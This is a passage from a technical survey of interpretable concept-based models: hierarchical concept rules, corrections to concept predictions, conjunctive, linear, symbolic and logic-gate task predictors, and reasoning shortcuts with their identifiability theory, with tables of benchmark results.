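The correction makes the rule "red" true and leads the selector to give that rule most of the weight. Both changes were needed, because "ripe" would have scored only 0.2 with the old weights, and 0 with the new weights but the old value of "red". The change in "ripe" also changes "sellable".

The selector's weights change because it receives both the new value of "red" and a different part of the latent vector. That vector contains two smaller vectors for each concept, one for "true" and one for "false", much as in a concept embedding model. For each parent, the selector receives only the vector that matches the parent's current value. As a result, a person can't always work out the effect of a correction from the rules, unlike in the Memory Reasoner's face, bird and review models.

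Corrections spread only from parents to children. If the person had set "ripe" to 1 instead, "sellable" could have changed, but "red" would have stayed at 0, even though a ripe apple is more likely to be red.

Mistakes spread along the same paths. The misread colour also made "ripe" and "sellable" wrong, and no choice of weights could have prevented this because both rules for "ripe" were false. If the two rules had been "red" and "not red", the selector could have used the latent vector to correct the prediction, but then the rules would not have explained it. The selectors are also not trained on such mistakes, because training uses the true values of the parents.

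### Accuracy and corrections in the experiments

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues tested the model on CUB, MNIST addition, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset, with three runs on each. CIFAR-10 has no human concept labels, so the researchers had a vision-language model label the photographs, using a list of concepts written by a language model. Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore measures agreement with the vision-language model.

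The synthetic dataset uses pairs of handwritten zeros and ones and has seven concepts. The first concept is true for 70% of the pairs whose first digit is 1 and false for all others, and the second concept depends on the second digit in the same way. Even an encoder that reads every digit correctly will get the first concept wrong for at least 30% of the pairs that start with a 1. Each of the other five concepts is the exclusive-or of two earlier ones, except that 5% of the labels that should be false are true. The images leave the first two concepts uncertain, but the correct values of those two largely determine the other five, so the dataset is well suited to corrections that spread from one concept to others.

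The researchers compared three other ways of predicting concepts:

- an ordinary neural network that predicts each concept independently, as most concept models do;
- a Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model, which models the concepts jointly, so that correcting one can change the others;
- a Causal Concept Graph Model, which learns a graph like the hierarchical model's but passes information along it through neural networks, so a person can see which concepts affect "ripe" but not how.

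The hierarchical model predicted concepts about as accurately as these competitors, so the rules did not reduce accuracy much, even though predicted parent concepts can be wrong. In a separate test on MNIST addition, the researchers reduced the number of concepts. The hierarchical model and the Causal Concept Graph Model still predicted the sum accurately with small concept sets, but the stochastic model and an ordinary concept bottleneck model did not.

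Correcting concepts helped the hierarchical model far more than the independent network. Part of any gain is automatic because each corrected concept now counts as right, and this is the only gain the independent network can make. How the hierarchical model compared with the other two competitors depended on the order of the corrections.

| Order of corrections | Hierarchical model compared with the stochastic and graph models |
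|---|---|
| Following the learned graph | similar or better |
| Most uncertain concept first | better, except on the synthetic dataset |
| Random | on CUB, better than the graph model but worse than the stochastic one; on MNIST addition and CIFAR-10, similar to both |

The first row is the paper's main result, and it uses a correction order that favors the hierarchical model. The paper describes this order in two conflicting ways, but starting with the source concepts fits the stated reason that early corrections can affect more of the graph. The researchers also gave the Causal Concept Graph Model the hierarchical model's graph. This let them correct the same concepts in the same order, but it prevented the Causal Concept Graph Model from using its own graph. A birdwatcher who corrects mistakes as they notice them is closer to the random order, where the stochastic model did better on birds.

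A correction can also make other, correct predictions wrong. If the encoder missed that an unripe apple is red, correcting "red" may lead the model to change its correct prediction of "not ripe" to "ripe". Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, warn of this risk for all models that predict concepts jointly. In their model, corrections that spread to other concepts worked better than ordinary ones on coloured MNIST addition and especially on CUB, but worse on CelebA, where they consider the dependencies between concepts too weak.

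### Supplying rules before training

A person can shape the hierarchy before or during training. They can force a concept to be positive, negative or irrelevant in a given rule by setting the probability of that role to 1. They can also prevent one concept from being a parent of another, or decide which concepts are sources and which have no children.

These options matter because the model can treat the final answer as another concept. It could then define "black throat" in terms of "raven", which is of little use to someone asking why the bird is a raven. In the MNIST experiment on predicting sums, the researchers prevented this by forbidding the sums from having children.

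They also tested whether supplied rules can replace labels. On MNIST addition, they gave the model rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of 10 others and forced those 10 to be sources. They then trained it with different numbers of concept labels. With the rules, the model stayed accurate with few labels, and it needed fewer than the same model without the rules.

Once the model predicts the 10 source concepts correctly, the 18 others follow from the rules. During training, the rules also let the model learn source concepts from labels on the concepts derived from them. For example, if a rule defines a sum in terms of two digits, an image pair labelled only with its sum still provides a gradient for the digits. DeepProbLog also learns digits from sums and supplied rules, but the hierarchical model can combine supplied rules with rules it learns.

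MNIST addition is a favourable case because its rules are exact. An ornithologist's rules would have exceptions, and the experiment doesn't show how the model performs with such rules. As in the Memory Reasoner, a supplied rule is only one of those the selector can choose, unless the person controls the concept's whole rulebook. If all ten rules for "ripe" are "red and not green", the model uses that definition whatever the weights are.

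### Why the graph does not show causes

The researchers published several learned rules as examples of what the model had picked up.

| Concept | Rule | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| black throat | not yellow throat | CUB |
| first digit is 0 | not 1, not 2, and so on | MNIST addition |
| engines | four wheels | CIFAR-10 |
| hooves | long neck | CIFAR-10 |
| a dock | a port and a tire | CIFAR-10 |

The digit rule works as a definition if it excludes all nine other digits, since each image shows exactly one digit. The rule for "black throat" is weaker. The researchers explain it by saying that a throat cannot be both black and yellow, which is why the rule gives "no" for a yellow throat. But a white throat also satisfies "not yellow throat", so for a white-throated bird the selector has to give most of the weight to rules that evaluate to false. The rule for "hooves" works for horses, but an ostrich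 requires the same weighting.

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues stress that the model does not try to learn causal relations in the data, so a link between long necks and hooves does not mean that long necks cause hooves. The graph shows which concepts the model uses to compute which others. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this causal transparency and distinguishes it from causal reliability, which requires the graph to match the causal structure of the world. A fully transparent model can still connect two concepts that are independent in reality.

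The synthetic dataset shows why accurate predictions don't establish the direction of an arrow. The researchers generated the third concept, c₂, as the exclusive-or of the first two, c₀ and c₁, which makes c₀ the exclusive-or of c₁ and c₂ as well. Despite the noise, this reversed rule holds for at least 95% of the examples, so a model could learn it and still predict well.

In medicine, confusing the two could do harm. A model might predict "fever" from "takes paracetamol", because people with a fever often take it. Correcting "takes paracetamol" to true would rightly make the model more confident about the fever, but that doesn't mean stopping the drug would cure the fever.

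The rules are, however, more informative than many other concept graphs. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for instance, each edge holds the learned strength of the relation between two concepts. A strong edge between "red" and "ripe" shows that they are related, but not when the model calls an apple ripe.

### What remains opaque

The hierarchy changes which parts of the model are opaque, but some still are. A neural network still predicts the source concepts, and the latent vector has no readable meaning. Each non-source concept also has an opaque selector, whereas the Memory Reasoner has such selectors only for its answers.

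The universality proof with the rules "c" and "not c" therefore applies to every concept that has a parent, and two rules per concept are enough. For example, if the rules for "ripe" are "red" and "not red", the selector alone decides whether an apple is ripe. If "sellable" then depends on "ripe", a reader sees two logical steps, but the first doesn't explain why the apple was classified as ripe or unripe.

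In their comparison of concept models, Debot, Barbiero and colleagues rate the model's predictions as fully interpretable and the Memory Reasoner's as only partially so. A few months later, Debot and Marra listed it among models whose concept prediction is "(partially) interpretable", which is more accurate. They left measuring how much such models trade interpretability for accuracy when predicting concepts to future work. One could adapt their sidechannel test by fixing the weights of each selector and counting how many concept predictions change.

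Later comparisons have mostly used the older models. For example, De Santis and colleagues used the Memory Reasoner and the Deep Concept Reasoner to test how growing concept sets affect conjunctive rules. The evidence for the hierarchical model therefore comes mainly from the paper that introduced it.

Even perfect rules between concepts would not show what the source concepts mean. If the encoder recognises "red" by the colour of the conveyor belt, every rule that uses "red" inherits the mistake. Colamonaco and colleagues, including three of the hierarchical model's four creators, address this with a model that compares parts of an image with a limited set of stored image parts, each with a list of concepts. "Red" is true if some part of the image resembles a stored part listed as red. A person can inspect the stored parts and correct their lists. When the model was trained on deliberately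 faulty labels for coloured MNIST addition, such corrections raised its concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

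## Rules over a hundred concepts, and other kinds of expression

Conjunctive rules can work well with nine concepts but fail completely with a hundred. De Santis and colleagues, who presented their mixtures of stored expressions at ICML in 2026, also tested the Memory Reasoner and the Deep Concept Reasoner on image datasets with concept lists of different lengths. With all 112 bird concepts, the Memory Reasoner identified the correct species in about 0.5% of the CUB photographs, no better than guessing among 200 species.

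All results in the table are percentages. The Memory Reasoner has two rules per class. AWA2 has images of 50 kinds of animal. The short versions of AWA2 and CUB keep only some of the original concepts.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy | Memory Reasoner | Deep Concept Reasoner | Linear layer | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2, short | 9 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 74.2 | 97.6 |
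| CUB, short | 22 | 95.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 81.3 |
| AWA2 | 85 | 99.5 | 96.4 | 26.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| CUB | 112 | 95.1 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 68.6 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 78.5 | 9.8 | 17.2 | 81.5 | 87.6 |

De Santis and colleagues describe the errors on CUB and CIFAR-10 as near 100%. The Memory Reasoner's error on CIFAR-10 is closer to 90%, but that is also chance level with ten classes. The linear layer, which picks the class with the highest weighted sum, performs well with the long lists of concepts.

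### Why a long conjunction breaks

De Santis and colleagues blame the form of the rule, because one wrong concept makes a whole conjunction false. Suppose the encoder gets each concept right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that every concept in a rule is right is then about 60% for a 10-concept rule (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.3% for a 112-concept rule (0.95¹¹²). The selector can't correct the error if the wrong concept appears in every rule for the species.

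To test this, the researchers trained the models on random subsets of the CUB and CIFAR-10 concepts. As the subsets grew, both conjunctive models became less accurate, while the linear models became more accurate.

Errors on the animal photographs must cluster. With 85 concepts at 99.5% accuracy, independent errors would leave only about 68% of the photographs without a mistake, yet the Memory Reasoner got 96% right. An encoder that mistakes one animal for another gets many concepts wrong at once and makes no mistakes on most other photographs. Errors on the bird photographs probably cluster too. If so, far more than 0.3% of those photographs should have all their concepts right, and a score at chance needs further explanation.

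The training labels may partly explain this. De Santis and colleagues trained all the task predictors on true concept labels, which in the usual version of CUB are the same for every bird of a species. Prototype training drops concepts that vary within a species from the rules, so it had none to drop, even if the encoder predicts some of them badly. Training on predicted concepts could have led it to drop the unreliable ones.

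The published sizes of the rules suggest that training also failed. For the short version of CUB, with one rule per species, they work out at 22 concepts per rule, about 17 of them negated, which is plausible because most of the listed features are absent from any given bird. For the full version, the figure is about 66 concepts per rule, slightly more than half of them negated. Few birds, if any, could satisfy such a rule, even with perfectly predicted concepts. Assigning the three roles at random would give about 75 concepts per rule, half of them negated. So the arithmetic of long conjunctions is right, but it may not be the main reason for the score of 0.5%.

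### Ten species in 2024 and 200 in 2026

Debot and colleagues had already tested the Memory Reasoner on the same 112 concepts and reported a score of 60.1. That seems far higher than 0.5%, but the two tests measured different things.

| | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a separate yes/no question for each of 10 species | choose one of 200 species |
| Score | ROC AUC, where chance is 50 | accuracy, where chance is 0.5% |
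| Memory Reasoner | 60.1 | about 0.5% |
| Network without concepts | 64.1 | 81.7% |
| Concepts used to train the rules | predicted | true |
| Network that processed the photographs | ResNet18 | DINOv2, a stronger one |

For a model that only answers "yes" or "no", the ROC AUC is (1 + h − f) / 2, where h is the share of the species' birds that it accepts and f is the share of other birds that it accepts. A score of 0.60 therefore requires h to exceed f by only 0.2. Rules that missed four out of five birds of their species but accepted no others would score 0.60. The calculation is approximate for the Memory Reasoner, which averages over rules, but it shows that the 2024 score was easy to reach. To choose among 200 species, by contrast, the model needs a true rule for nearly every photograph. The 2024 result was not good evidence that conjunctions work on 112 concepts, so the 2026 result doesn't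 contradict it.

### Storing formulas instead of rules

De Santis and colleagues keep the Memory Reasoner's selector but allow the memory to hold other kinds of expression. Their Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts stores M expressions, or "experts", and computes

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) · Σₘ p(m | x) · p(y | c, tₘ),

where tₘ is the m-th expression and p(m | x) is the selector's weight for it. In the finished model, the selector's weights serve as probabilities for drawing a single expression, and only that expression computes the answer. A reader then has just one expression to check, although an undecided selector could draw a different one for the same input next time.

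In the linear version, each expert is a set of weights that gives every class a weighted sum of the concepts. In the symbolic version, the user lists the operators they understand, such as +, × or sine, and a program searches for formulas that use only those. This search is called symbolic regression. Training has three stages:

1. The concept encoder, the selector and M small neural networks learn together. The networks are placeholders for the formulas, and the selector learns which inputs to send to which network.
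2. For each placeholder, a program called PySR looks for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs on the inputs it serves. PySR keeps 40 populations of 60 formulas, alters and recombines them, and favours those that are both accurate and short.
3. The formulas replace the networks. Training then adjusts the numbers in the formulas together with the encoder and the selector, but leaves the structure of each formula alone.

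The second stage resembles the older practice of extracting a formula from a finished network. The third stage removes that practice's main weakness, a possible mismatch between the formula and the answer, by using the formula to compute the answer.

One test uses computer-generated images of a pendulum and a lamp. The concepts are the pendulum's angle θ and the lamp's angle φ, and the models must predict the ball's horizontal position, which is 8 sin θ + 10. In the printed example, the symbolic model learned 8.00006 sin θ + 9.99994, which correctly leaves out the lamp's angle. The linear version, limited to one expression, learned 2.3583 θ − 0.0042 φ + 10.0064. Its average error was 3.04 on positions between 2 and 18, compared with 0.33 for the symbolic model. When the researchers replaced the predicted angles with the true ones, the symbolic model's error fell to almost zero.

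However, not every run recovered the formula. De Santis and colleagues count the edits needed to turn a learned formula into the true one, and report an average of 0 in one comparison and 7.02 in another, with a wide margin of error. In a test on arithmetic with handwritten digits, one printed formula for subtraction is "first digit − 0.83 × second digit". The 0.83 should be 1, and being able to spot such mistakes is a good reason to have a readable formula.

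Using several formulas helps when different inputs need different calculations. In a set of school maths problems, the concepts are the three numbers in the text, and each answer requires one of four calculations. The average error fell from 5.12 with one formula to 1.40 with four. But the black-box selector chooses which calculation to use, which is the hardest part of solving a word problem.

The researchers also changed the allowed operators to suit different simulated users. These are the results for the pendulum. A node is a number, a concept or an operator in the formula.

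| Allowed operators | Average error | Average number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| + and − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, − and × | 2.12 | 19.3 |
| the full list, including sine | 0.46 | 6 |

A student who hasn't learned trigonometry gets a formula that is three times as long and much less accurate. A new user needs only a new formula search, since the encoder and selector from the first stage stay the same. But if the third stage follows, it adjusts the encoder and selector too, so two users may end up with slightly different models.

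### Counting nodes

De Santis and colleagues mainly measure complexity by the total number of nodes in all the stored expressions. The formula 8 sin θ + 10 has six nodes: θ, the numbers 8 and 10, sine, multiplication and addition. A linear expression over n concepts with no zero weights has 3n + 2 nodes (n concepts, n + 1 numbers, n multiplications and one sum), or 338 for 112 concepts. A conjunction has one node per concept, one per negation and one for "and". The Memory Reasoner's rule for the sooty albatross, with 19 positive and 93 negative concepts, has 206 nodes.

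Plotting errors against nodes gives a frontier of models for which no other model has both fewer errors and fewer nodes. The table shows this trade-off for the birds, with two expressions per species.

| Type of expression | Correct with 22 concepts | Nodes | Correct with 112 concepts | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive rule | 61.0% | 5,552 | 0.5% | 1,769 |
| Linear | 68.4% | 18,413 | 70.0% | 81,508 |
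| Symbolic (+, −, ×) | 60.4% | 16,102 | 69.0% | 60,210 |
| Small neural network | 75.4% | 466,371 | 75.5% | 9,937,864 |

No type of expression is best everywhere. Conjunctions are a reasonable choice on the short list for someone who values brevity, while the linear model is the better of the readable options on the long list. On the birds, neural task predictors were 5 to 7 points more accurate than the linear expressions and lay on the frontier, although De Santis and colleagues conclude that such networks are rarely worth their size.

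The 81,508 nodes are too many for a person to read. Linear training was meant to shorten the expressions by penalising large weights and then deleting those below 0.000001, but this removed almost none. The single-expression model kept a weight for all 112 concepts in each species' sum.

The totals also need care. For the Memory Reasoner on the full AWA2 data, with one rule per animal, the total is only about 78 concept mentions for 50 animals, or fewer than two per rule on average. Rules that short could hardly tell 50 animals apart with 95% accuracy, so the count must have missed most of the concept mentions. The model's place on that frontier is therefore doubtful.

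Another problem is that the node count leaves out the selector. On the short version of AWA2, the linear model's accuracy rose from 74.2% with one expression to 97.3% with two. Many animals have the same nine concept values, so the selector must be separating them. Its choice works like an unnamed tenth concept that adds nothing to the node count.

### New weights for every input

Without the requirement of a finite memory, a network can write a new linear expression for each input. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, introduced such a model, now known as LICEM. It is the linear counterpart of the Deep Concept Reasoner and computes

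y = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + b.

One network takes each concept's embedding and outputs a weight between −1 and 1. Another takes all the embeddings and outputs the constant b, so that an input with no true concepts doesn't always score 0. But because b depends on the input, it can also influence the answer without any concept.

The weights can do the same. An apple and a pomegranate are both red and round. LICEM could weight these concepts 0.9 and 0.8 for the apple (total 1.7), and −0.9 and −0.8 for the pomegranate (total −1.7). Each sum is correct and easy to check, but roundness counts in favour of "apple" in one and against it in the other.

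In the 2026 comparison, LICEM was about as accurate on CUB as a model that stored two linear expressions per species (70.4% versus 70.0%) and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 (87.3% versus 85.5%). For the crested auklet, a seabird, LICEM's weights on "brown underparts" spread continuously around zero, while the stored model had two values that a person could look up in advance.

Weights generated anew for each input were also fragile. In tests that replaced half of each input with noise, LICEM's average error reached about 100 on regression tasks. The model recovered poorly even when the researchers corrected every concept, because the noise had also corrupted the weights, and correcting concepts doesn't restore them. Models with the right stored formula recovered after the concepts were corrected.

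### Logic gates inside a weighted sum

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, combine logic with weighted sums. Their model first pairs up concepts at random and assigns each pair to a unit. The unit uses product logic to compute all 16 possible yes/no functions of two inputs, or gates. For concept scores a and b, exclusive-or is a + b − 2ab, and "a implies b" is 1 − a + ab. Each unit learns a weight for every gate, with the 16 weights adding up to 1, and outputs the largest weighted result:

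z = maxᵢ gᵢ · zᵢ(a, b).

Here zᵢ is the result of gate i and gᵢ is its weight. Each class's score is a weighted sum of all the units' outputs.

Gates can express some rules much more compactly than conjunctions. The rule "an odd number of these ten concepts is true" takes 512 conjunctions but only nine exclusive-or gates, if their outputs can feed into further gates. In small tests with known rules, the model recovered exclusive-or over two and three concepts. It also learned rules about objects in computer-generated pictures without error, while the Deep Concept Reasoner misclassified between 0.4% and 1.7% of them. In the picture test, the units' outputs were the answers, with no weighted sum after them.

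On real photographs, the weighted sum is there, and accuracy improved.

| Model | CUB | AWA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on concepts | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Neural network on concepts | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logic gates, then weighted sum | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| The same with only 8 gates | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

These figures aren't comparable with those of De Santis and colleagues, because this model uses soft concepts, all 312 CUB attributes and a different image network. The eight-gate version keeps "and", "or" and simpler functions but drops exclusive-or and implication. Vemuri and colleagues take its lower accuracy as evidence that a variety of gates matters. Accuracy on CUB fell from 81.6% with one layer of gates to 58.8% with three.

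The accuracy also depends on giving concept errors little weight in training. The best CUB model gave them a weight of 0.01 relative to answer errors. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy dropped to 47.2%. The plain linear model was trained with the same low weight, so the comparison in the table is fair, but the low weight is a reason to check what the concepts in the gates mean.

These predictions take some work to follow because the CUB model has 250 units, so each species' score is a sum of 250 terms that each combine two concepts. The linear model has 312 terms, but each is a single concept. The printed gate may also be only part of what a unit computes. Suppose a unit for "red" and "soft" has a weight of 0.8 on exclusive-or and 0.2 on "or". For a red, hard fruit, both gates give 1, so the unit outputs 1. For a red, soft fruit, exclusive-or gives 0 and "or" gives 1, so the unit outputs 0.2,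 all of it from "or".

Some gates are also easy to misread. For the ringed kingfisher, Vemuri and colleagues show the unit "a spotted wing implies black upper parts". The implication is true of every bird without spotted wings, so a high output is weak evidence for a kingfisher unless the reader also looks at the wings. Because random pairs worked as well as learned ones, sharing a unit doesn't mean that two concepts belong together. With 250 independent random pairs, about 62 of the 312 concepts would not appear in any unit.

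The model did respond well to corrections. Vemuri and colleagues replaced the output of the most misleading unit with the result of its gate on the true concepts. On the photographs where this fixed the prediction, the model's confidence in the right species rose by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.21 for a linear model with two concepts corrected. However, finding the most misleading unit requires knowing the right species, which someone using the model in practice wouldn't know.

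### Using fewer concepts for easy inputs

Another way to shorten an explanation is to stop adding concepts once the answer is clear. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of patterns that a sparse autoencoder has found in the internal activity of an image or language network. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each input with a few active patterns from a large collection. The patterns become concepts in the sense used here only at the end, when an automated procedure gives them names, which a person should still check.

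To choose among them, the researchers train an ordinary neural network as a teacher. In each round, they find the inputs where the predictions of a simple linear student differ most from the teacher's, and add the pattern that best accounts for the remaining difference. They then retrain the student with a random cut-off, sometimes using only the first three patterns and sometimes the first forty, so that it learns to work with different numbers of patterns. When the student classifies a new image, it takes the patterns in order and stops when its confidence passes a threshold.

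Reaching 90% confidence took two active patterns for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog. For a difficult photograph of a polar bear, it took five to reach 50% and 14 to reach 95%. Across six image datasets, the method kept 145 patterns on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Skin lesions were the hardest case, and the student needed 135 patterns to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

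Two patterns are easier to take in than 112 weights, but they don't fully explain the answer. The explanation omits patterns that the student checked and found inactive, though their presence might have pointed to another animal. Patterns after the stopping point might also have changed the answer. Stammer and colleagues warn that the selection makes the student faithful to its teacher but not necessarily correct. If the teacher recognises polar bears by the snow, a short list will probably include snow, though a person can find it there more easily than among thousands of patterns.

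### What a weighted sum costs the reader

De Santis and colleagues report linear expressions for some of the animals in the nine-concept test. The expression for "squirrel" has a constant of 0.46 and weights that include 4.45 for grey, 1.88 for paws and 2.33 for solitary. The expression for "rabbit" has a constant of −3.53 and weights of 0.40, 6.42 and −8.13 for the same concepts. Assuming that both expressions belong to the same expert, a grey, solitary animal with paws gets these scores when the encoder misses some of its features.

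| True concepts according to the encoder | Squirrel | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| grey, paws, solitary | 9.12 | −4.83 |
| paws, solitary | 4.67 | −5.24 |
| grey, paws | 6.79 | 3.29 |
| paws | 2.34 | 2.89 |

The animal is still correctly classified as a squirrel after either mistake alone, and is misclassified only when both occur together. The conjunction "grey and paws and solitary" would have failed at the first mistake. But the squirrel's score means little without the other animals' scores for comparison, and no single line of the table defines a squirrel.

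A conjunction states a sufficient condition for a prediction. Once the selector has chosen "red and round and not soft", those three conditions are enough for "apple", whatever else is true of the fruit. A weighted sum also has sufficient conditions, but often a great many. Suppose ten concepts have equal weights and the model predicts "yes" when at least seven are true. Writing this rule as conjunctions would take 120 of them, one for each way of choosing seven concepts out of ten. If each concept is independently wrong 5% of the time, the sum recognises 99.9% of the fruits that have all ten properties, compared with 60% for a conjunction of the ten. But the sum also accepts fruits that lack three of the properties, which the conjunction would reject.

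This matters most where one condition should override all others. If a rule for prescribing penicillin contains "not allergic", it can't recommend the drug to a patient the encoder has identified as allergic. A weighted sum offers the same protection only if the negative weight for "allergic" outweighs everything the other concepts could add. To check this, a doctor has to add up all the positive weights and the constant for every stored expression.

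## Correct answers from wrong concepts: reasoning shortcuts

A prescribing rule's "not allergic" condition protects patients only if the model's "allergic" concept is true for those who have the allergy. Training on correct answers does not ensure this, because a model can reach them through concepts or rules that mean something other than intended. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

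*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its encoder learns from dashcam images labeled only "stop" or "go". Suppose the encoder predicts "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never predicts "pedestrian". Every answer is still correct, because the car has to stop in both cases. But when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation mentions a red light that is not there.

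The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the encoder with another rule, such as "in an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian". The car would then drive on while a person is crossing. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would still be valid, but it would not ensure that the car stops for real pedestrians.

### Given rules and learned rules

The car's rule is correct, and only its concepts are wrong. A model that also learns its rule can get both wrong at once. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. In the paper's example, a model sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The training data contain even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs, but no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

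Suppose the model has the correct rule, "add the digits and take the remainder after dividing by 2". The encoder is meant to read the digits, but it could output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. A 7 and a 2 then become 1 and 0, and the rule correctly gives "odd". This works for every pair, including those missing from training, so testing the answers cannot reveal that the encoder does not distinguish a 3 from a 7.

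A model that learns its own rule could encode parity in the same way and then subtract the second value from the first.

| Pair | Encoded as | First minus second | Correct answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| even, odd | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | no |

The −1 at least looks wrong. A model with conjunctive rules could fail less visibly, because the rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even" also fits all the training pairs. For a 2 and a 7, this rule gives "not odd", which is plausible but false. The correct rule, exclusive-or over the parities, is longer because it takes two conjunctions.

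Adding even-odd pairs to the training data would rule out the subtraction, but the model could still answer every pair correctly by encoding parity and learning exclusive-or. This would still be a shortcut, because the concepts were supposed to be digits.

To predict the sum of two digits correctly, a model must tell the digits apart, provided that the encoder processes each digit separately and training covers all pairs. If the encoder gave 3 and 7 the same value, the model would have to predict the same sum for 3 + 0 and 7 + 0. This is why a model such as the Deep Concept Reasoner can learn digits from sums alone. It could not learn to distinguish 3 from 7 from parity alone, because replacing one with the other never changes the correct answer.

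### When training can identify the concepts and the rule

To state what a model should learn, Bortolotti and colleagues describe it with two functions. The function α turns the true concept values g into predicted values c, averaged over the inputs that have those true values. The function β turns c into an answer, and β* is the correct rule. The model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

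Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames each concept's values one to one. Every learned concept must correspond to exactly one true concept, and the rule must undo any reordering or renaming.

For example, suppose an apple model's first concept turns out to mean "not soft" and its second means "red". If the correct rule is "red and not soft", the model has the intended semantics when it has learned "first and second". The parity encoder does not have the intended semantics, because no renaming can turn its two values back into ten digits. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not have the intended semantics. If the rule is given rather than learned, it cannot undo a renaming, so the concepts must match their names exactly.

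One can count the shortcuts in which α and β are deterministic, meaning that each combination of values always leads to the same result:

number of joint shortcuts = number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in training − number of pairs with the intended semantics.

In the driving example, the two concepts, pedestrian and red light, have four combinations of truth values, three of which mean "stop". If the rule is given and all four combinations occur in training, the encoder must map "neither" to itself but can map each of the other three to any of those three. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 encoders, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the model also learns the rule, 216 pairs of encoder and rule fit the data. Eight have the intended semantics, and the other 208 are shortcuts. If no training image shows both a pedestrian and a red light, the number of shortcuts rises to 35 with the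 given rule and 376 with a learned one.

For the parity task with only the smallest few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues found 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model learns the rule together with the concepts.

Their main theorem states that if the number of deterministic joint shortcuts is zero, every model that fits the training answers as well as possible has the intended semantics. The theorem needs three assumptions:

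1. The input determines the true concepts. Formally, there is a function f* with g = f*(x) for every input x.
2. The true concepts determine the answer, so β* gives exactly one answer for each g.
3. The task predictor becomes less certain when the encoder hedges between concept values that lead to different answers.

For the third assumption, let ω(q) be the probabilities that the task predictor gives to the answers when the encoder outputs the distribution q over concept combinations. Let [c] be the distribution that is certain of c. If c and c′ lead to different answers, then for every λ between 0 and 1

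max ω(λ[c] + (1 − λ)[c′]) < max( max ω([c]), max ω([c′]) ),

where the maximum of ω is the probability of its most likely answer. Without this condition, a model could divide its belief between a right and a wrong reading of the input and lose nothing in training.

### Why real datasets fall outside the theorem

Photographs often violate the first assumption. A leaf may hide a bird's bill, yet CUB's species-wide labels still describe the bill. Incomplete concept sets, such as the one that cannot separate apples from pomegranates, violate the second assumption. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a theory without these two assumptions would be technically challenging, and that without the second it may be impossible to deal with shortcuts.

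The third assumption holds for several common designs, but the theorem also requires the answer to depend only on the concept predictions. So the theorem does not cover the Deep Concept Reasoner or a Memory Reasoner whose selector receives information from the image.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the number of shortcuts is rarely zero. Suppose the encoder is perfect but one combination of concepts never occurs in training. A task predictor that can represent any function may then give any answer for that combination, and each wrong answer is a joint shortcut. CUB, with one set of concept values per species, covers at most 200 of about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Many of the others are impossible in a real bird, but an encoder can still predict them.

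Restricting the task predictor to short rules reduces the number of shortcuts, because a short rule must give many combinations of concept values the same output. Some shortcuts can remain even with a rule like "the first digit is odd and the second is even", which is as short as a rule that uses two concepts can be.

### Six models without concept labels

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on answers alone, with five runs each. DeepProbLog was the only one that received the correct rule. The others were:

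- a concept bottleneck model with a readable task predictor, which had a weight for every combination of two digits in the digit tasks;
- Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns concepts together with a truth table and evaluates them with fuzzy logic;
- a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilistic logic;
- an ensemble, called BEARS, that combines several encoders with one learned truth table;
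- a self-explainable neural network, which computes a new weight for each concept from the input, much as LICEM does, and also learns to reconstruct the image.

Concepts learned without labels have no names, so the researchers matched them to the true concepts in the way that gave the highest correlation, then computed the macro-F1 of the concept predictions. To score a rule, they reordered the true concept values with the same matching, fed them into the learned task predictor and compared its outputs with the correct answers. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

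| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
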